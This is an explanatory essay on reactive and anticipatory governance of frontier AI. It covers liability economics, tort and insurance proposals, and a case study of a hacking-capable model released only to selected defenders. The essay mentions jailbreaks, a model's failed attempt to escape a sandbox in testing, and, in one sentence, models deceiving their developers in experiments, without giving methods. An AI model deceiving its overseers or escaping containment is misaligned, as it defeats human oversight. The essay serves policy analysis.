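# Reactive and anticipatory governance of frontier AI models with dual-use capabilities

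## What are reactive and anticipatory governance of AI?

Reactive and anticipatory governance are two ways of dealing with the dangers of a new technology. Under reactive governance, rules and decisions take effect after the technology is in use or has caused harm. Under anticipatory governance, people assess the likely dangers beforehand, prepare responses and, where the case is strong enough, intervene before harm occurs. Governments have mostly governed frontier models reactively. Frontier models are the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by what models can do, with no fixed threshold of size or computing power.

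Much of the difficulty comes from dual-use capabilities, which can be used both for good and to cause serious harm. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help engineers fix them or help attackers exploit them, and the task is much the same in both cases.

### The reactive cycle

The reactive course has five steps: build, test, deploy, restrict and litigate. Different people are in charge at each step, and they know different things.

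The engineers at a company building an AI model can estimate how capable it will be. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that researchers still understand the inner workings of models poorly. Officials know less than the engineers because developers have commercial reasons not to share what they learn.

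The company then tests the model's abilities and safeguards, sometimes with help from government institutes and outside firms. Safeguards are measures that keep people from using the model for harm, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and checks on users. Testers also try to jailbreak the model, which means getting it to do what the safeguards should prevent. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which draw out some forbidden help in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of it. The company reported that its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, but the company thought it likely that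 someone eventually would. Testing is informative, but results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

Next the company deploys the model, and it largely decides for itself how. It can open a hosted service to everybody at once, use staged access, releasing the model to selected users first and to wider groups later, or publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse, fix a safeguard or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall open weights, and Bengio and colleagues add that users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where no one is monitoring. In every case, knowledge about the model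 grows fastest at this step, because a very large number of people start trying things that no tester thought of.

In reactive governance, officials restrict a model after a danger appears. They may have little evidence when they act. According to Anthropic, a report of one narrow jailbreak led the US Commerce Department to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Finally, someone sues, and a judge decides whether the officials had the power they used and whether they used it properly. The judge considers the model's danger only where it bears on those questions. Judges can also disagree, as they did in a separate dispute after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal judge in California found that the label was retaliation for the company's public criticism of the government, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank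 Check'*. A divided appeals panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon and accepted its national security grounds, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

In this sequence, most of the evidence comes after the most important decision, which is whether to release the model. This may be a good way to learn if early harms are small and a later correction repairs them.

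### The Collingridge dilemma

The technology policy researcher David Collingridge described the general problem in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. However, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

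A technology becomes harder to change through what Collingridge called entrenchment: other technologies come to depend on it, so changing it means changing them too. He described a related trap in energy supply, where planners who fear a shortage forecast high demand and build large, centralised plants. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more. The growth in demand then seems to confirm the forecast, and smaller or more economical systems look like the riskier choice.

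Liebert and Schmidt (2010) point out in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that Collingridge criticised the dilemma himself and proposed ways of keeping a technology controllable, so he did not read it as proof that control must fail. His approach relies more on making mistakes cheap to correct than on foresight. He advised decision makers to keep several options open, prefer designs in which errors show up quickly and cost little, and consider the "control cost", which is the cost of remedying a decision that turns out to be mistaken.

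Control cost is a useful measure for AI because it varies so much with the form of release. The developer of a hosted model can easily cut off access, but customers who have built the model into their work bear the loss. That loss grows the longer they rely on the model, which is entrenchment in Collingridge's sense. Staged access keeps the loss small for a while because fewer people depend on the model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it after release.

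Frontier models also fit the dilemma imperfectly. Liebert and Schmidt point out that it assumes a technology has an early phase and a late one, and note that Collingridge was not very specific about either. But frontier models come in series, often only months apart. A new model arrives when its predecessor is already in wide use, and experience with the predecessor informs the decision about the new one. Genus and Stirling draw a similar idea from Collingridge, that knowledge about a class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid the big mistakes even when no one yet knows how a particular technology will behave. How much this helps with AI depends on whether the new model extends its predecessors' capabilities or does something they could not do at all.

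### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems gain capability quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society open to serious damage.

Collingridge worried that a technology could become too well established to change, and the evidence dilemma adds the worry that a bad rule could become established in the same way. That is a fair reason to hesitate, but there is little time to do so. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025. By the following spring, Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos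 Exposed*.

*Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI policy, connects the two dilemmas. It argues that the social risks of AI are hard to forecast until companies deploy the systems at scale, and that by then regulation is difficult. It presents anticipatory governance as the response, and the European Union's AI Act as an attempt to write that response into law.

### Anticipatory governance

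The idea of anticipatory governance developed around nanotechnology. In 2003 the US Congress passed a nanotechnology research act that also called for work on the technology's effects on society, and David Guston and his colleagues at Arizona State University won funding for a centre to do some of that work. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) defines anticipatory governance as a society-wide capacity to act on a variety of inputs and manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible", a condition that reflects Collingridge's problem.

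Guston divides the capacity into foresight, engagement and integration, and the centre tried all three. For foresight, it wrote scenes of plausible futures and held workshops on them. One workshop was with a laboratory designing a table-top device to detect disease before symptoms appear, and it led the scientists to change the focus of their research. For engagement, the centre ran a National Citizens' Technology Forum in 2008, in which lay people at six sites across the United States deliberated about nanotechnology and human enhancement. Guston concluded that ordinary citizens can reach discerning judgments about a technology that is still emerging. For integration, the centre placed social scientists inside laboratories. Ten doctoral students took part in a set of twenty such studies on three continents, and typical findings included changes in how the scientists worked. Guston holds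 that the three activities have to go on together, a requirement called "ensemble-ization". For example, citizens need scenarios to deliberate about, and scientists need to know what citizens value.

Guston firmly distinguishes foresight from prediction. Foresight, in his sense, sets out several plausible futures for people to debate without requiring anyone to pick the one that will happen. For example, a health ministry can prepare for a model that gives novices real help with dangerous pathogens without forecasting the year a company will build it.

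Anticipatory governance also differs from the precautionary principle, which is a rule about what to do under uncertainty. In the mild wording of the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stricter versions would hold a technology back until its developers prove it harmless. Anticipatory governance contains no such rule, and an assessment may lead to a ban, a release with some monitoring, or no action. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, object that precaution gives little guidance about what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks, and that strict rules may drive development to countries with less oversight. They discuss anticipatory governance under the same heading as precaution, but their own proposal is close to Guston's idea. They want governments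 to build institutions, expertise and flexible legal powers now, so that they can regulate competently if the need becomes clear. They expect this to place a negligible burden on AI companies, which is more plausible for the whistleblower protections they propose than for mandatory government testing, which they also propose.

Licensing, which requires developers to get official permission before releasing a model, is one possible tool of anticipatory governance. Guston places licences among the many options between "doing" a technology and "banning" it, along with liability, treaties, standards, testing regimes, codes of conduct and public protest. A government could govern in anticipation without licensing, and licensing would involve no foresight if officials only checked that the forms were complete.

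Guston's *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) responds to critics who thought nanotechnology was too ill-defined to govern, the public knew too little about it to contribute, and his own approach was too close to the scientists to escape their hubris. He acknowledges that bringing in excluded voices may not be a complete solution. His 2010 article reveals a more practical weakness, which is that his centre could inform decisions but had no authority to make them. The centre had demonstrated a national citizens' forum, and Guston asks who would hold one with the aim of influencing policy directly.

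### Knowledge and power

Acting in advance requires both knowledge about a model and legal power over it. The knowledge comes from pre-release assessment, which examines the model's capabilities and safeguards before people outside the developer can use it. The legal power to delay, limit, suspend or withdraw a model is called intervention authority.

In 2026, Anthropic knew what its model Mythos Preview could do and chose to give it only to a group of critical-infrastructure providers. As Just Security stresses, no regulator could have required that choice, so public safety depended on the company's goodwill. The article also maintains that no government could have stopped a wider release, which now looks too strong because the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict another Anthropic model, Fable 5, in June. The department acted without an interagency review, which the responsible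 official told Congress was not required (S&P Global, 2026). It lifted the controls before the end of the month, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) reproduced. The government has not explained its concern in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the restriction prevented anything.

### Four areas of capability

How much assessment and authority a government needs before release depends on the kind of harm. The World Internet Conference sorts risks by urgency and consequences. Urgency covers how often harm already occurs, how fast it spreads and how long the chance to intervene lasts. Consequences cover reach, duration and reversibility. The conference recommends rapid response for frequent but local harm, and long-term monitoring for broad effects that build up slowly. It recommends testing before deployment, with the option of postponing release, only for harm that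 is urgent, widespread and hard to reverse. The sorting is qualitative, without numerical cut-offs, and excludes military uses. The conference also acknowledges that risks of the same type can call for different responses, and that their urgency changes as abilities spread and safeguards improve.

Four areas of capability raise the question of timing most sharply:

- Hacking can do harm within hours of a flaw's discovery, and although defenders can repair the software afterwards, they cannot take back stolen data.
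- Biological misuse would probably take longer to prepare, since an attacker needs materials and laboratory skill as well as information, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading.
- Persuasion works gradually and across many people, often with no single event to alert officials, and a correction may reach voters only after they have voted.
- When a model informs military decisions, deaths can follow within minutes of a wrong recommendation, and the government that would have to restrict the model is also the one using it.

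## When is it enough to act after harm?

Acting after harm can mean stopping the activity that caused it or making someone pay for it. An order to withdraw a model helps only if it comes before most of the harm has happened. But a lawsuit can still do some good years later, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Economists have studied this deterrent effect since the 1970s and compared it with safety rules that apply in advance.

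### Liability and safety regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1983; published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1984), is the best-known comparison of liability, which applies after harm, and regulation, which applies before it. Shavell named four factors that decide which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

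Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) puts the argument into mathematics. An injurer spends an amount x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes the total cost, x + p(x)h. But an injurer who faces only liability considers its own cost, x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that someone sues and y is what the injurer owns. The two totals match only if a suit is certain and the injurer can pay in full. Otherwise, the injurer takes too little care. Regulation fails differently, because regulators cannot see how much harm each party might do. They set one standard to suit the average, which is too strict for the safest parties and too lax for the most dangerous.

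Whether liability or a uniform standard works better can depend on how much the parties own and how often victims sue. In Shavell's numerical example, the possible harm is evenly distributed between $10,000 and $100,000. Liability works better when each party owns $70,000 and victims sue 65% of the time, but the standard works better when each party owns $60,000 and victims sue half the time.

Private parties usually know more than officials about the risks they create, which favours liability over regulation. Shavell points out that an official knows very little about the chance that a particular tree will fall on a neighbour's garage. Likewise, an AI developer knows its own model better than any official does. However, Shavell makes an exception for risks that take medical, epidemiological or ecological expertise to judge. Biological misuse may be one of them, since a government laboratory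 could know how hard a pathogen is to grow when an AI company does not. Developers can also be wrong about their own models.

Liability is also cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to check everyone continuously. But this advantage is small for frontier AI. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that only five to ten American firms build such systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Examining so few developers would cost a government very little compared with what they spend. The delays caused by examination are likely to cost society much more than the inspectors' salaries.

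The case for regulation is stronger when those who cause harm are likely to escape being sued. Shavell lists harms that are hard to trace to their source, that appear only after many years, or that are spread so thinly that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. AI could cause all three. A hacker has good reason to hide which model helped with an attack, and a court could not easily put a price on what a voter lost by believing a false message.

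A company's ability to pay for harm depends on the size of the harm. A large AI company can compensate a customer whose records its model deleted, but it probably could not compensate everyone harmed by a pandemic. Shavell uses similar cases, such as nuclear accidents and dam collapses, to explain why society regulates some activities in advance.

### When a company cannot pay

An example with invented numbers shows how a company's interest can differ from society's. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion harm, and safeguards costing $500 million would cut that chance to 0.2%. The expected harm would fall from $1 billion to $200 million, saving society $800 million, which is more than the safeguards cost. But if courts could collect only $20 billion from the company, its expected payments would fall by $160 million (0.8% of $20 billion). That is less than the safeguards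 cost, so the company declines them. If it also has a 50% chance of not being sued, its expected payments would fall by only $80 million.

| What courts could collect | Chance of suit | Company's gain from the safeguards | Does it pay $500 million for them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | $800 million | Yes |
| $100 billion | 50% | $400 million | No |
| $20 billion | 100% | $160 million | No |
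| $20 billion | 50% | $80 million | No |

Even a company that could pay for all the harm it causes may decline to take precautions if it expects to avoid being sued half the time.

These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under the more common negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that negligence gives a stronger incentive, because a company that takes enough care is not liable. In the example, if a lawsuit were certain and courts required the safeguards, a company would buy them once it had $50 billion to lose, compared with $62.5 billion under strict liability. With $20 billion to lose, it would not buy them under either rule.

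*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) discusses several remedies, including a tax equal to the expected harm. In the example, the tax would be $1 billion without the safeguards and $200 million with them, so the company would save $800 million in tax by installing them. It could afford the tax even though it could never pay for the harm. But the government would have to know the probabilities of harm before anything had gone wrong. A simpler remedy is to require the safeguards by law.

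Compulsory insurance could have the same effect as the tax if insurers charged less to companies that took more care. Companies have little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If the company with $20 billion bought cover for the full $100 billion, four-fifths of its premium would go towards losses it would never have to bear. Shavell also warns that insurance weakens the motive to take care when insurers cannot observe it. His example is a nuclear plant whose insurer cannot tell how well the plant trains its operators. Similarly, an AI insurer could check that a filter is installed but would find it harder to check whether staff take a worrying test result seriously.

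*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) is more optimistic. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, points to insurers that audited their customers, enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. Critics cite insurers that underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier developers more careful about catastrophes, but probably only if the government requires it. Trout proposes a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, to cover the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A developer could not meet the requirement with a captive, an insurer that it owns and that covers only that developer. The proposal relies partly on the market, but it also needs a law that takes effect before any harm.

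### Using liability and regulation together

A government can combine safety standards with liability for harm. In Shavell's model, the combination is best whenever liability gives a reasonable but imperfect incentive to take care. The standard can then be lower than it would be without liability, because the parties who could do the most harm take more care than it requires for fear of being sued. In the numerical example, the best standard without liability requires $86.12 of care. It falls to $70 when the parties own $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, but when the parties own $60,000 and victims sue half the time, it stays at $86.12 and liability adds nothing. For frontier AI, this suggests that light rules may be enough for harms that companies could pay for, while rules against catastrophe should be as strict as they would be if nobody could sue.

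Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found another reason to combine liability and regulation, which applies even to a company that can pay in full and is sure to be sued. Under the negligence rule, a company has to guess how much care a court will demand. The working-paper version by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) shows that the effect on how much care it takes depends on how uncertain it is. If the company is nearly sure what the court will demand, a little extra care greatly reduces its chance of losing, so it takes more care than is worthwhile. If it has almost no idea, extra care makes little difference to that chance and it may avoid liability even with too little care, so it tends to take too little.

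Kolstad and colleagues cited genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty because in the 1980s nobody knew what a court would expect of the industry. Frontier AI is in a similar position today, with few precedents for what counts as reasonable care in releasing a model. A minimum safety standard helps by ruling out the lowest guesses about how much care a court will require. It should be set below the ideal level of care, since companies that worry about a stricter court will do more than the minimum. But if companies are already too careful, any standard that forces them to take more care makes matters worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, later found that the argument needs one more assumption, which they consider mild.

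Kolstad and colleagues also suggest relying on regulation alone when victims have no chance of winning a suit. They mention harms so new that nobody understands their consequences, though people suspect they could be catastrophic. Some of the biological and military uses of AI fit that description.

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Shavell's model treats harm as a sum of money and leaves out what people might learn by waiting. Arrow and Fisher studied the value of such learning for decisions about developing wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government that leaves a valley alone can still build there if it later learns that the valley has little natural value, but a government that builds first cannot get the valley back if it learns that the valley was precious. Keeping the valley for now therefore has an extra value, even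 for a government that is indifferent to risk. The French economist Claude Henry described the same "irreversibility effect" in 1974.

The OECD defines quasi-option value, a term from economics, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only when there is uncertainty and a chance to learn during the delay. Delaying a model's release has no such value if nobody tests the model in the meantime.

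The argument applies most directly to the release of open weights. But even after a company withdraws a hosted model, some of the harm people did with it will remain. Delay can also cause irreversible harm. For example, a hospital might lose patient records to an attack that the delayed model would have helped prevent. So the value of waiting is a reason to count irreversible losses from both release and delay, and it does not always favour delay.

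A second calculation, also with invented numbers, shows how much depends on recall. Suppose a month's delay for testing costs society $200 million in lost benefits. The model has a 1% chance of causing a $50 billion harm, so the expected harm is $500 million. Testing catches 60% of dangerous models, and the developer can fix those at no further cost.

If nobody can undo the release, testing first prevents $300 million of expected harm, and the delay costs $200 million. But if the developer can recall the model in time to cut the expected harm by 90%, to $50 million, testing first prevents only $30 million of it. The delay still costs $200 million, so it is better to release the model and watch it closely.

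The answer depends on how good the test is. If a model can't be recalled after release, testing is worth the delay only if it catches more than 40% of dangerous models. The test also has to avoid flagging safe models as dangerous. If a mistaken ban cost society $5 billion, a test that led to bans on 2% of safe models would cancel almost all of the $100 million advantage. Nobody knows the true numbers for any frontier model, but the calculation shows which ones to look for.

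### The timing condition

Recall limits the harm only if it comes quickly enough. Reaction works only if

**time to detect + time to decide + time to enforce < time until irreversible harm.**

All of these times are counted from when someone begins to misuse the model, which may be long before an official hears about it. Suppose criminals use a model to break into hospitals, and the first irreversible harm comes after three days. The developer needs two days to notice, officials need a week to decide, and the developer then needs an hour to cut off access. The response comes about six days too late, and it would still be late if the officials took only two days. If the criminals instead used the model for fraud, and banks could reverse the payments for 30 days, the same response would come in plenty of time.

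Detecting harm is often the hardest step to speed up, because criminals hide what they do. Governments have more control over how quickly they decide. The US Commerce Department, for instance, skipped an interagency review when it restricted Claude Fable 5. Governments can enforce a restriction quickly on a hosted model, but they cannot enforce one on an open-weight model.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Officials who decide in a day may choose the wrong response, and faster decisions usually rest on less evidence. A government that is too slow to help the first victims may still protect later ones. That delay may be acceptable when some customer records are stolen, but not when a dangerous pathogen is released, because the first case may lead to all the others.

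### The case for waiting for evidence

The best argument for acting after harm is that people learn what a model really does by using it. Officials who wait can respond to harms that have happened, so they are less likely to ban something harmless, and people enjoy the benefits in the meantime.

Early rules can miss their target. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a California bill, SB 1047, that would have regulated models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. OpenAI had found that a model performs better with more time to think about a question, and a threshold based on training does not count that time.

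Ball and Ramakrishnan support some rules before harm occurs. They argue that these rules should apply to the large developers, whatever models they build, and should mainly help the public and the government gather evidence. Writing in July 2025, they called the dangerous properties of models "murky and contested". That no longer describes hacking well, given what Claude Mythos Preview could do by the following spring. It is still a reasonable description of other dangers, such as whether a model that deceives its developers in an experiment would do so in ordinary use.

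The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* starts from the same fact, that some dangers appear only in use, but concludes that governments should intervene before training and decide which systems are too risky to build at all. It notes that people got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch, despite thorough testing. But if testers cannot recognise every danger in a finished model, officials will find it even harder to recognise one in a model that does not exist yet. Banning a system before it is built seems justified only if its first serious failure could be catastrophic.

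The case for acting after harm is strong when the harms are milder, and governments should be willing to learn from experience with them. It is weakest when the first clear evidence would be a pandemic, because that evidence would come too late to be useful.

### Tort liability as a deterrent

Tort law, which lets victims sue those who injure them, could make developers careful without officials having to approve their models. The law professor Gabriel Weil is the leading advocate of using it this way. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he replies to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law mostly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil thinks liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers create risks for other people. It also lets the companies, which know their models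 best, choose the precautions.

Weil thinks current American law is inadequate. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he objects that victims have to prove negligence and that courts can rarely award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. He would prefer strict liability, which the law already imposes on activities that remain dangerous even when people are careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier development to two such activities, blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

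Strict liability does not help if the damages are too large for anyone to pay. Weil accepts in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. He proposes charging for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company's conduct creates a 0.01% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $1 billion. The same conduct has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident. If courts added $10 billion in punitive damages to the minor accident, the company would expect to pay $1 billion, equal to the expected harm, and would have the right incentive to avoid the catastrophe.

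This is ingenious, but it works only if a minor accident comes first and the same precautions would prevent both the accident and the catastrophe. Weil concedes that companies might work hard to eliminate the small accidents, which serve as warnings, without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small accidents would also reduce the large risk. Even then, a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that had not happened, and the company would need to be able to pay $10 billion.

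Weil would address the shortage of money with compulsory insurance. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's announcement of a talk he gave in February, describes insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. To set the requirement before a model is released, someone would first have to measure those capabilities.

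## Can limited early access protect against a model's hacking ability?

Hacking ability is easier to measure before release than most dangerous abilities, because a tester can see whether a model broke into a practice system. In April 2026, Anthropic used such measurements in deciding to keep Claude Mythos Preview from the public. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had an equally capable model.

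According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Its staff had already used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic attributes these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, which also makes it useful for ordinary work.

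The programme relied mainly on choosing trustworthy users. Anthropic monitored their activity but did not block risky requests, because defenders may need to exploit a flaw to learn how serious it is.

### What the tests found

Anthropic reported its own tests in a system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks. The model solved all 35 hacking challenges that Anthropic took from the Cybench set on each of ten tries, so that test had become too easy to be informative. In CyberGym, the model had to reproduce known flaws in real open-source software from descriptions of them. It succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model.

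A third test was closer to a real attack. Anthropic gave the model 50 categories of crash in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to develop an exploit, a way of using a flaw to make a program do something forbidden. Mythos Preview did this reliably and could use four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. However, almost every success in the main test relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had already fixed. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines an attack. The result is therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview is skilled at exploiting flaws, but not that it could break into an up-to-date browser.

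Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, and estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It could not finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

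AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview that overcame this failure. The newer version solved the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. An official who relied on the first evaluation would have underestimated the newer version, which had the same name.

Both simulations were easier to attack than a well-defended network because they had no active defenders, and the model started with network access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, but did not know whether it would succeed against strong defences. In another external test, the model failed to find a new way out of a properly configured sandbox with current patches. But its scores in AISI's tests were still rising when it reached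 the testers' limit on how much text it could process, so a determined attacker might achieve more with it.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes between finding software flaws and exploiting them. On an index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage at finding flaws was less clear. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked code library, tried the model after other AI tools had already examined the code. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

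Epoch AI describes Mythos 5, released in June, as modestly better than Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported in a later system card that its successor, Mythos 5.1, equals or exceeds Mythos 5 across the company's own hacking tests.

### The defender's head start

Early access gives defenders a head start, but four steps have to be completed before it ends. Someone has to find and confirm a flaw, then report it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers have to write and release a patch, and users have to install it. Users who haven't installed the patch are no safer, and they may be in more danger once it is released, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw.

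By convention, researchers keep a flaw secret for 90 days after discovering it, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out if that happens sooner. In a May update to its Glasswing announcement, Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. Some maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, asked the company to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

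A few weeks of early access may be enough to protect a browser, because one organisation controls the code and most copies update themselves. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Mozilla later found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview.

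Hospitals and factories usually take much longer to patch their machines. A scanner or a pump controller may contain code from several suppliers, and its manufacturer has to build each patch into the product and test it. The hospital or factory then has to find a time when it can safely stop the machine. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The library's developers have fixed the flaw, but their fix does not update all the devices that contain the library.

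The following invented figures show the difference:

| Step | Browser | Hospital device |
|---|---|---|
| Find, confirm and report the flaw | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Patch the original code | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Build the patch into the product and test it | none | 12 weeks |
| Install it | 1 week | 26 weeks |
| Total | 5 weeks | 42 weeks |

If attackers got a comparable model after 26 weeks, the browser would be patched with 21 weeks to spare, but the hospital device would be exposed for 16 weeks. Even the browser would be safe only from flaws found early enough, because the patch for a flaw found in week 24 would arrive after attackers had the model.

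Nobody knew how long the head start would last. Anthropic expected another company to release a model with similar hacking ability in 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Just over three weeks after the announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also complete the simulated attack on a company. But Epoch AI still rates the version of Mythos Preview that partners received as much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws. And a rival's model ends the head start only if attackers can use it freely, which OpenAI's safeguards were meant to prevent. Open-weight models are a more lasting problem. They trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months in hacking tests in 2025, and AISI has since found a smaller gap.

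Organisations that cannot patch in time have to limit the damage in other ways. Anthropic recommends secure default settings, stronger login checks and detailed logs, which help even when a flaw remains open. Britain's National Health Service closed its open-source code after receiving reports of flaws under Glasswing, which may slow some attackers but does not fix the flaws. Willison (2026), in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*, calls that decision poorly considered and cites government advice to keep code open by default.

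### How many flaws defenders fixed

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. For example, the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Most of the partners' results are confidential, so the best public figures come from Anthropic's separate scan of open-source software.

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers and knew of 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws across 680 projects and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share of flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

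Many of the recent reports were still within the 90-day period in November, but the reports from May were not. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by 22 May, more than 900 of those early reports would have lacked a known patch more than five months later. This figure overstates the danger somewhat, because some reports were mistaken and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But even when a patch exists, users may not have installed it.

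The delay begins before maintainers hear of a flaw. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws on to maintainers, along with another 3,225 findings that had no outside review. Finding flaws now takes little effort, but checking and fixing them still requires scarce human labour.

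Independent experts have questioned Anthropic's figures. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the company's records in September and found 421 patches on its dashboard but only 202 in its detailed ledger. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% as serious. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check the comparison against the public ledger. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but that does not explain why its patch totals disagree.

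The figures are better for organisations that fix their own code. Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Epoch AI also found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose after Mythos Preview appeared, to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Some of that rise may be due to the money spent on searching rather than the model's skill.

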